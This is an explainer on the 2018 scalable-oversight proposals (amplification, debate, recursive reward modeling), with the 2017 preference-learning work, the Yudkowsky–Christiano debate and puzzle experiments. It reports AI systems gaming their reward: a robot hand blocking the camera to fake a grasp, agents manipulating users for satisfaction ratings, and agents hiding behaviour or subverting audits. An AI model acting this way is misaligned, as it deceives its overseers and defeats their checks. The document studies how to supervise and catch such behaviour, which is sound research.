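# Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling: the 2018 proposals for supervising AI on tasks beyond human judgment

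## The problem: training AI on tasks that people cannot judge

Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling are three methods for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge without help. Safety researchers at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT, proposed amplification and debate in 2018. Safety researchers at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, proposed recursive reward modeling the same year. AI systems learn from some measure of how well they are doing, and for many tasks that measure has to come from human judgment, which is limited. All three methods try to extend what people can judge by having AI systems help them produce the judgments used in training.

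### Where training signals come from

A machine learning system improves by adjusting itself in response to a training signal, which is any indication of how well it is doing, such as a label, a score or a human verdict. Researchers usually take the signal as given and study how to learn from it, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that the signal has to come from somewhere. A system cannot learn a task without a signal, and it may learn something nobody wanted if the signal is wrong.

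Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the paper that introduced iterated amplification, sorted tasks by the source of their signal. They crossed three sources with two ways of training. In supervised learning, the system sees examples together with the right answers and learns to produce such answers itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in some environment, receives numerical rewards and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. The result is a table of six cases, each with an example:

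| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

An algorithmic signal is one that a program can compute, such as the score in a game of Go or whether a list of numbers is in order. The program can compute it as often as the learner needs. A human signal comes from a person who either performs the task, for instance by labeling a photograph, or judges how well the system performed it. Most people can tell good driving from bad, for example, even though nobody has a formula for driving well.

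The tasks in the last column are difficult to train AI on because people cannot judge the results. A single person cannot design a complicated transit system, or take in enough of the relevant data to tell whether a proposed design is good. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network as further examples. The results of such work can eventually be measured, for example by looking at economic growth several years after a policy decision, but an AI would learn very slowly from feedback that arrives years late.

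In 2018 most machine learning practice was either supervised learning from human labels or reinforcement learning with a programmed reward, which are two of the six cells. Researchers had begun to explore reinforcement learning from human signals. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for tasks beyond human scale.

### Learning a reward from human preferences

The people behind the 2018 proposals also did much of the work on reinforcement learning from human signals. In 2017 six researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind ran a joint experiment, and each of the three proposals had at least two of them as co-authors. The obstacle they faced in 2017 was the amount of grading, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn a task, and no one can grade all of it.

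Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by training a second system to stand in for the person. Such a system is now known as a reward model: it learns from human feedback to predict how good an outcome is, and it then scores the agent during training. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the predicted reward.
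2. A program picked pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person said which clip was better, or that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them.
3. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores. Some mathematics is then necessary to get from comparisons back to rewards. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are R1 and R2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

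exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

Equal totals give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

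The researchers first tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then spent three to five seconds on the average comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent outperformed a standard algorithm that had access to the score, because the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. These figures call for some caution because each result with real human feedback comes from a single run.

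Although no score for backflips existed, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in less than an hour. In that time the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. A reward model is useful here because a backflip is hard to specify in a formula and hard to demonstrate with a robot's joints, but anyone can recognize one.

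The experiment also showed how a reward model can fail. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the work, reports that the person had to review only about 0.1% of the agent's behavior, but had to keep reviewing throughout training. When feedback stopped early, the agent continued exploring and reached situations for which the reward model had no feedback, and the model sometimes overestimated their value. As a result, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong hit the ball back and forth endlessly without winning or losing a point.

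### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The endless rally in Pong is one case of a more general problem. When people cannot measure what they want, they train on a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it. Christiano and colleagues take the example of a system that is supposed to bring long-term benefit to society. Long-term benefit is too complicated to measure, but user-reported satisfaction is easy to measure and may well be a good proxy, since products that satisfy their users tend to do some good. However, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reported satisfaction may discover that it can raise its ratings by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users, without benefiting anyone.

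Economists call this Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The link between satisfaction and benefit held for the behavior that people had seen when they chose the proxy. A strong optimizer searches well outside that range, and nothing in the optimization favors honest ways of raising the number over dishonest ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot. A robot that cleans well will normally use bleach in proportion to the cleaning it does, but one rewarded for using bleach might simply pour it down the drain. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which introduced recursive reward modeling, notes that researchers routinely measure translation quality with BLEU, an automatic score that is a poor proxy for what they care about and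 yields degenerate results when a system optimizes it directly.

A person's verdict can be a proxy too. In one of the 2017 tests, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to the evaluator to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The fix worked because the evaluator knew what a grasp looks like and only lacked a good view of it. It is much less clear what would help an evaluator who cannot follow the merits of a transit plan.

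### Scalable oversight in 2016 and in 2018

Researchers call this area scalable oversight. The term comes from Amodei and colleagues, who listed it in 2016 as one of five practical problems in preventing accidents with machine learning. They were concerned with tasks that people can judge, but not often enough to provide all the feedback needed for training. For example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot want to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No user will do that thousands of times, so the robot has to train mostly on signs that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The robot should also throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. Asking people whether they have lost anything is a reliable way to check this, but the robot can do it only occasionally.

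Amodei and colleagues discussed semi-supervised reinforcement learning at greater length than any other remedy. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions, although its performance on all of them counts, so it has to learn which easily observed signs predict the true reward, and under what conditions. A robot might find that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection quite well, and later that a check for visible dirt is nearly as good a predictor and takes less effort. The scheme would also discourage some cheating, such as hiding a mess under the rug, because the user's reaction would then no longer predict the true reward.

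All of this assumes that a careful inspection gives the right answer. If it does, the problem is how to train AI with limited human feedback, and the 2017 experiment went much of the way towards solving that, at least for games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. With the two costs that close, there is little to gain from reducing the feedback further.

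The 2018 proposals addressed a harder problem because they did not assume that people could judge the AI's behavior. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. The next group includes tasks that a person cannot perform but can judge, such as the backflip. In harder tasks, the behavior is too difficult to understand without help, or an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. OpenAI's post on the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), mentions an agent that works in computer security and another that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. In such cases, a few more hours of inspection may not help. A reward model won't help either, because it will reproduce any mistakes in the judgments it learns from.

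Scalable oversight has since come to include this harder question. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, treats the oversight of very capable systems as a matter of safety, no longer one of data efficiency or human effort, because people may be unable to tell whether such a system is serving their interests or deceiving them.

### Self-play and Expert Iteration

When the OpenAI researchers looked for a way to train systems beyond the level of their teachers, they had AlphaGo Zero in mind, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by studying thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none. It started with random moves and learned by self-play, competing against copies of itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0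 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength, but it does not by itself explain where better moves come from. For that, AlphaGo Zero relied on a training loop that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had developed independently under the name Expert Iteration. The loop has two parts. The apprentice is a neural network that looks at a position and suggests a move at once. The expert is a tree search, a slow procedure that explores many possible continuations before it settles on a move. One round goes as follows:

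1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a collection of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and picks a move.
3. A new apprentice trains, by supervised learning, to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice then guides the search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger, and the next round begins.

Anthony and colleagues tested the parts separately on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A network trained to imitate a plain tree search played about as well without searching, winning 87 of 162 games against the search. A search guided by this network won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network halved the search's speed, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. After many rounds of training, their program beat MoHex 1.0,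 a former champion program, in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, called it a proof of concept for a way of training AI systems that people could trust (*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, 2017). AlphaGo Zero trains a fast network to predict the outcome of a slow search that uses the same network, so the training target is always slightly better than the network's own output. Christiano proposed keeping this training method but replacing the search over moves with many calls to a weak question-answering system, first to break a question into pieces and then to answer each piece.

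The analogy does not extend to the training signal, however. One reader of the essay remarked that somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random, whereas a question-answering system has no such signal. According to the amplification paper, Expert Iteration improves play towards an objective set by the game, but amplification has no external objective, and a good answer is defined only by how a person splits up questions and combines the answers. Debate is closer to Go because it keeps self-play between two matched opponents, but a human judge decides who wins instead of the rules.

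### The three papers of 2018

The debate paper, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, appeared first, on 2 May 2018, but amplification was the older idea. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they cite a paper called "Amplification", by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, as in review. That paper came out on 19 October 2018 under a longer title. Shlegeris had also done the work at OpenAI.

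Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg then published the paper on recursive reward modeling on 19 November 2018. All worked at DeepMind, Krueger as an intern. Leike, Martic and Legg had been the DeepMind researchers on the 2017 experiment, working with Christiano, Amodei and a third researcher from OpenAI. DeepMind announced the new paper a day later in *New safety research agenda*. The announcement described the recursive step, in which agents help people evaluate other agents, as an instance of iterated amplification.

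## Iterated amplification: how the scheme works

### The essays of 2014 to 2018

Paul Christiano worked out most of iterated amplification in online essays, beginning several years before the paper. In December 2014 he described an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed, in contrast to a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to bring about a certain outcome.

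Christiano thought that approval-directed agents would fail more gently than goal-directed ones. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the problem, because people who noticed it would change the goal. But if Hugh, the overseer, rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, just does careless work, and people soon notice. However, Arthur never does better than Hugh can recognize. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggested starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and making both more capable together.

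In January 2016 Christiano proposed a precise definition of what a person would conclude with unlimited help. In it, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. He can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on forever. Christiano called this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu describes an infinite tree of people in boxes who break questions down, pass the pieces to other boxes and get the answers back instantly. Zhu argues that such a tree could do as much mental work as the whole US economy, since a company consists of teams of teams of people. Christiano later used the name for a stronger version, in which the people can also talk to one another directly and share an external memory.

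It may be possible to approach an infinite tree step by step, though nobody can build one. In October 2016 Christiano described a single step, which he called capability amplification. A person with plenty of time and computing power uses a weak question-answering system to produce better answers than it gives by itself. Suppose the system alone cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person can ask it how to measure solubility, then how much salt will dissolve in a liter of water, then how much sugar. The system answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

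Christiano also considered what might stop this process. He used "obstruction" to mean a level of ability that amplification cannot get past, however often it is repeated. A possible example is a team whose members have never seen calculus, work for one day each, and have to write a good textbook on general relativity. It may be that none of them could understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who could still write correct sentences about it together. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem, and it came up again in his 2018 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

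Repeated amplification also takes a lot of computation, because each further level of consultation multiplies the number of copies at work. Distillation addresses this by training one model to give the slower, amplified system's answers directly. The next round can then start from the distilled model, so the person again needs only one level of help. Christiano drew a parallel between this process and Go in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. By early 2018 the scheme was also called iterated distillation and amplification, a name from a summary by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Zhu recommends her summary as an introduction.

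### The procedure in the 2018 paper

Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training procedure for answering questions. It has four components:

- H is a human expert, who may not be able to answer the question alone.
- X is the agent in training.
- Amplify(X) is H working together with several copies of X. H puts subquestions to the copies, looks at their answers and then decides how to answer the original question.
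- H′ is a second model, which learns to imitate the part that H plays in Amplify(X).

X learns from Amplify(X) as it would otherwise learn from a person alone. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X. For a question Q, H asks a first subquestion, X answers it, and they repeat this a fixed number of times before H gives a final answer A. A program records every subquestion, every answer from X and the final answer.
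2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H did, both the choice of each subquestion and the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X. This time the program keeps only the pairs of Q and A.
4. X trains on those pairs by supervised learning, so that it learns to go straight from Q to A.

H′ is meant to save the person's time. It only has to learn how to find a useful subquestion and combine the answers, which Christiano and colleagues expected to take much less data than learning a whole task. But its training has to continue throughout, because X's answers change as X improves, and a person reacts differently to nonsense than to a usable estimate.

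Many questions concern more material than one person can take in. For example, someone may ask about the biggest risks in a hundred-page design document. A person can still split this question into subquestions after looking at a few parts of the document. Ideally, the subquestions depend on less and less of the document until each one concerns only an isolated fact. The training questions must also include every subquestion that arises, or X will never learn to answer them. For a realistic task, the designer would have to put together a suitable range of questions.

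Christiano and colleagues trained X by imitation, but they suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from Amplify(X) and train X to maximize it. A model that imitates the composite well gives roughly the answers the composite would have given. Training X to maximize the composite's score instead pushes it toward any answer that scores well, including answers that fool the composite, which makes Goodhart's law a safety problem again.

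### From random answers to a very large team

At the start X answers at random, so its answers to H's subquestions are useless and Amplify(X) is hardly better than H working alone. X first learns to copy H's answers to questions that H can answer without help. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, X learns to answer the harder questions directly, and the process repeats. Throughout, X learns from Amplify(X), which stays modestly better than X.

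In OpenAI's example, a person could split the job of defending a network into considering attacks on its servers, attacks on its routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest tasks are ones a person can demonstrate, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. The AI system learns those first. People then use the system to solve slightly larger tasks, and their solutions become the training data for the next stage.

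If all goes well, X approximates a team of copies of H that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Suppose that H always asks two subquestions and X learns perfectly. After one round, X can do the work of one person. After two rounds, it can do the work of three people (H and the two copies H consulted), and after three rounds, the work of seven. After n rounds the number is 2ⁿ − 1, which passes a million at the twentieth round. Nobody ever has to assemble such a team, because each round adds only one level of questions to what X can already do.

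The tree of questions is needed only during training. Afterward, X answers a question directly, perhaps by a completely different method, such as using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues considered this flexibility important because, although people can often divide an interesting problem into parts, solving the parts separately may take far more work than considering them together.

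The drawback is that people have overseen how the composite reaches its answers, but not how X does. Zhu warns that no agent produced by distillation thinks like HCH, though this is commonly misunderstood, and nothing in its design forces it to. It is supposed to think in ways that HCH would approve of, but Zhu admits to being confused about the sense in which it does.

### Comparing two transit designs

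Amplification has no outside objective, so X has to learn the goal from how H splits questions and combines the answers, while also becoming competent. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a public transit system.

People may judge such designs badly, and each real result would take ten years to arrive. With amplification, a person starts by asking which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what risks each one carries. The paper breaks the first two questions down further:

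| First level | Second level |
|---|---|
| Which design is more useful? | Which needs does each design serve well or poorly? |
| | How much capacity will each have, and how many people are likely to use it? |
| | How fast and how reliable will each be? |
| Which design costs more in total? | What are the costs other than money, such as disruption and effects on the landscape? |
| | How much will construction cost? |
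| | How much will maintenance cost over time? |
| | How should immediate costs count against distant ones? |

Some of these questions are mostly factual. For the construction costs, one copy of X could find comparable projects and estimate their costs, and another could work out how the new project differs. The last question in the table is only partly factual. Copies of X can estimate the interest on a loan or the return on other uses of the money, but someone also has to decide how much the present matters compared with the future. Combining the answers involves other value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable.

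X trains on the final answers, so it should learn these value judgments along with the facts. Eventually it could also help weigh the considerations. If an outside measure of quality existed, an AI could search for the prediction method that scored best, and no person would need to propose the breakdown. Without such a measure, the breakdown defines the task, so two people who weigh costs and risks differently will train two different agents, and the scheme provides no way to determine which is right.

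Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to obtain a goal that nobody can write down. It infers what people want from how they behave. To go beyond human ability, it must predict what people would want if they could think better, which requires an accurate model of how human thinking falls short. Christiano and colleagues object that such a model would be extremely complex, and that no amount of data could single out the right one, since nobody ever observes people's true preferences. Amplification avoids this inference by giving people more help with their thinking, though whether the help is enough depends on how well the work can be divided into parts.

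### The assumption that teamwork helps

The key assumption behind amplification is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues left a convincing demonstration of this on real tasks to future work, but they gave reasons to expect the assumption to hold. They compared the copies to a team of people and argued that the copies are easier to organize in several ways.

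The main reason is that the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from the result. In the transit example, a final copy of X only has to compare the designs better with the subanswers than without them. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to do in parallel. Finally, the copies are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, so nobody has to manage the incentives, office politics and conflicting preferences that slow down human organizations. Even with these problems, human organizations often do much better than individuals.

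The last point is less reassuring than it looks, because employees spend years learning a field and talking to one another, and usually at least a few of them understand the whole product. A copy of X may see only one small piece of the work. Even a small gain also has to be repeated. Once X has caught up with the team, a team of the improved copies has to beat the improved X, and so on at every later stage. If the advantage disappears at some level, progress stops there, and Christiano's textbook example from 2016 shows why that might happen.

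### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theoretical foundations of AI safety. In March 2018 he wrote down his doubts about the scheme, which he knew from Cotra's summary and Christiano's earlier proposal, ALBA, and warned that he might have misunderstood it. The published version, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), includes Christiano's replies. Overall, Yudkowsky thought the scheme left too much open. Christiano could answer each objection separately, but some answers seemed to make other difficulties worse, and Yudkowsky saw no single version that avoided them all.

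Much of the exchange concerns alignment, meaning whether an AI system tries to help the people it works for and does not work against them. Yudkowsky argued that a system made entirely of aligned parts may not be aligned itself. He drew on John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who speaks no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. If the room as a whole understands Chinese and the person does not, the person's good intentions do not affect the answers. Yudkowsky used the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for an amplified system Christiano had once described to him, in which people each work for a single day and pass questions around without any of them seeing the whole.

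Zhu gives a more everyday example, in which the operator of an AI system wants to increase YouTube's revenue. The agents all mean well, but one group proposes increasing views as a subgoal, and another group, which does not know what the views are for, achieves it by counting every view three times.

Christiano replied that he was not relying on good parts to make a good whole. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures within a system. He wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimization, and then repeat the process. He agreed that aligned agents can together carry out an unaligned optimization, and that amplification works only if they can improve without doing so. His reply clarifies what the scheme has to achieve but not how to achieve it, which Zhu lists as a major open problem.

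Yudkowsky also doubted that many narrow thinkers could together do the thinking of a deep one. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel. He then imagined agents that know only arithmetic, are clever enough to learn algebra in a day, and stop permanently when the day ends. He asked how a system of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that nobody can properly understand without calculus. He could imagine it only if the agents blindly followed the steps of a larger program that contained the understanding they lacked, in which case their good intentions would not carry over to the program.

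Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle this was to run an experiment, though not on that example, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought the two of them disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results. Ought, a nonprofit, was already collecting evidence on how well people can break tasks down.

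Zhu defends the possibility with a chain of estimates. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that someone 20 points lower would need 100 years to match each year of that person's progress. If each of the next two 20-point drops slowed progress by the same factor, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years. Zhu suggests that people may find this counterintuitive only because they have no feel for what two billion years of thought could accomplish.

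Yudkowsky questioned the argument's assumption that a slower thinker eventually reaches the same answers as a faster one. He imagined a neural network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. A second network trained to reproduce the first one's later states would not get past that limit, even if it ran for longer. Without an outside score, nothing in the process would show that the play had stopped improving. Christiano accepted that amplification can never do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people, even those with little time each, would eventually arrive at good enough answers.

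Another difficulty is that each round copies the one before it imperfectly, so small errors may accumulate. Exact imitation was the part of the scheme that most interested Yudkowsky. Anyone can check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending cellphone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no hidden behavior of this kind. Whether an inexact imitation can be trusted depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy of Christiano known to differ only in being five IQ points duller, but not one that people merely could not tell apart from a human, because it might have any bad property that people cannot detect. Since the scheme also makes imitations of teams of imitations, he wanted to know how fast the original person's good qualities would fade.

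Christiano did not consider perfect imitation plausible, so he hoped to combine amplification with two other methods. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer has access to a weaker agent's internal reasoning and can tell when the agent has chosen an action for a harmful side effect. The smarter overseer would have to come from amplification. The other method is to look for the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly, or to find assurance that it won't. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

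Zhu discusses the accumulation of errors using the example of an agent after 100 rounds of copying. In the fuller scheme, imitation mainly gets each new agent started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified team rewards the new agent for good work and for explaining its reasons clearly. The team occasionally audits those reasons thoroughly and severely penalizes any sign of subversion. The new agent should be stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the amplified team, so the auditors always have the advantage.

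To handle ordinary mistakes, Christiano proposed combining agents that are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right almost always. The simplest way is a majority vote. If five such agents made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

Delegation is a second source of distortion. If a person asks an assistant to check that all is well, the assistant asks another assistant, and so on through 100 levels, the last one may have a very distorted idea of what the person wanted. Christiano's answer, as Zhu reports it, is to train for corrigibility, meaning roughly that an agent is extremely cautious about whether it is really helping and asks when it is unsure. His intuitions were that corrigibility has a simple core that an AI could learn easily, and that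 a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more corrigible, which would make errors shrink from round to round. He agreed that these intuitions might be wrong, in which case he would have been far more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

These safeguards answer the objection only if they work. The 2018 paper includes none of them, and in its scheme X learns purely by imitating the composite.

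Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone faithfully takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, a Go program that beats Shusaku, the nineteenth-century master, is easier to build than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. An AI that could imitate people well enough for the scheme might therefore be dangerous before anyone had aligned it. Christiano agreed about perfect imitation, but he wanted a scheme in which an imitation could be much less capable than a person, and make many mistakes, without becoming misaligned. Progress in language models has since weakened Yudkowsky's objection. Models trained to predict human text learned to write much like people long before they became powerful enough to be dangerous in the way he feared. It is less clear whether such an imitation keeps a person's good qualities in unfamiliar situations.

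Yudkowsky also recalled a version of the scheme that trained a million predictors to catch the dishonest ones, which would take about a million times as much computation. Christiano had since become pessimistic about that version, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly ruin the scheme, because developers of less safe AI would get ahead.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned and powerful AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. He was still excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano accepted the difficulties as legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. He thought that most of them would also affect any other approach, including MIRI's theoretical work, and that researchers would make more progress by attacking them directly.

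## Tests of amplification: five algorithmic puzzles and teams of people

Christiano had told Yudkowsky that experiments were the obvious way to settle their disagreement. A model that learns from answers it helped to produce might gradually start giving nonsensical answers, even if every question is split correctly. Christiano and colleagues tested this kind of training on puzzles that a short program can split. People might also be unable to split the questions that matter, and the nonprofit Ought tested how well human participants could split questions.

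### A program in the person's place

Tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype, and OpenAI expected real human participants to add complications. The researchers therefore chose five puzzles and wrote a program to play the role of H, the expert who splits questions and combines the answers. Each puzzle has a direct solution, which they pretended not to know. In the table, N is the size of the puzzle.

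| Puzzle | What X is given | Question | How H splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule that reshuffles N items | Where is item x after k reshuffles? | Do half the reshuffles, then the other half |
| Sequential assignments | N definitions of variables, most of them computed from two earlier ones | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, then evaluate the two variables in it |
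| Wildcard search | A function on strings of six bits, with N nonzero values | What do the values add up to for all strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 in place of the first star, then 1, and add the results |
| Shortest path | A network of N points and 2N one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, then ask how far it is from there |
| Union find | N points in separate trees, with one labeled point in each tree | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point |

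X receives the whole puzzle as input, but H never sees all of it. H learns about the puzzle by asking what the paper calls primitive questions, such as where one reshuffle sends a single item or whether a link runs from one point to another. The software answers these immediately and always correctly, and X answers all the other subquestions.

The shortest-path task is split less neatly than the table suggests, because H's subquestion can be as large as the original question. To find the first point on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question, then gets a second candidate by asking X again or picking a random neighbor of x. H checks that each candidate is next to x and, if both are, keeps the one closer to y. Progress therefore depends on H keeping better guesses over worse ones across many rounds. If the subanswers contradict each other, H can return a question mark instead of an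 answer.

Training began with puzzles of size 8 and worked up to size 64. The software raised the difficulty whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from the amplified system, so the difficulty could increase without anyone checking X's answers against the truth. At any time, half of the puzzles were of the current size and the rest were mostly smaller. Ordinary supervised learning also needed a curriculum like this to learn the puzzles in a reasonable time.

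### The thirteenth power of a permutation

A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a list to a place in the same list, with no two items going to the same place. Its 13th power is the result of applying the rule 13 times. Writing σ for the permutation, H uses two identities:

- for even powers, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x));
- for odd powers, σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, the 13th power becomes two applications of the 6th power and one lookup. Suppose that σ sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 back to 1, and that the question is where item 1 ends up after 13 applications. H proceeds as follows:

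1. H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 2.
2. H asks X for σ⁶(2), and X answers 3.
3. H looks up σ(3), which is 4, and gives 4 as the final answer.

X can answer the first two questions only if it has already learned 6th powers. It learned 6th powers from cases where H split one into two 3rd powers, and 3rd powers from cases where H made three lookups without needing help.

Splitting the question saves work only because X learns to give a 6th power in one step. If H split everything down to single lookups, the 13th power would take 13 of them, the same as applying the rule 13 times. X may also learn a method that H never used. In this example, the items form a cycle of five, so 13 steps lead to the same place as three, and a network that learned this could skip the halving.

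The researchers had to choose the training questions with the subquestions in mind. They drew small powers about as often as large ones, which gave X plenty of practice on the 6th and 3rd powers needed to compute a 13th power.

### Results of the 2018 experiment

On all five puzzles, X became nearly as accurate as a model trained by supervised learning on the correct answers. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. To produce each answer, the amplified system called X and H′, the model that imitates H, three to ten times. X then trained on that answer about ten times before it was discarded, so producing the answers took about as much computation as training on them. The two processes ran in parallel on separate machines, so training took no longer overall.

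The largest difference was in the amount of outside help. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed H to demonstrate its splitting on only 6,000 to 24,000 questions, depending on the puzzle:

| Puzzle | Questions on which H demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
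| Shortest path | 24,000 |

These numbers make the method look better than it is, because H followed a fixed rule of a few lines and H′ only had to learn that rule. Christiano and colleagues expected a realistic task to need many more demonstrations, and thought that imitating a person might require a high-quality language model. They still expected splitting questions to be much easier to learn than the whole task, since splitting a question with X's help is strictly easier than answering it without X.

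The experiment shows that the training can remain stable. Errors could have accumulated, because X was learning from a system that contained X, with no outside score. In the paper's results for permutations, X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was in turn a little less accurate on each level of question than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. For example, if X gets 95% of 6th powers right and its mistakes are independent, the amplified system gets about 90% of 13th powers right. But X approached perfect accuracy on the easy questions first, which removed most of the errors from the next level. The researchers also built the amplified system from an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one, which seemed to make training steadier.

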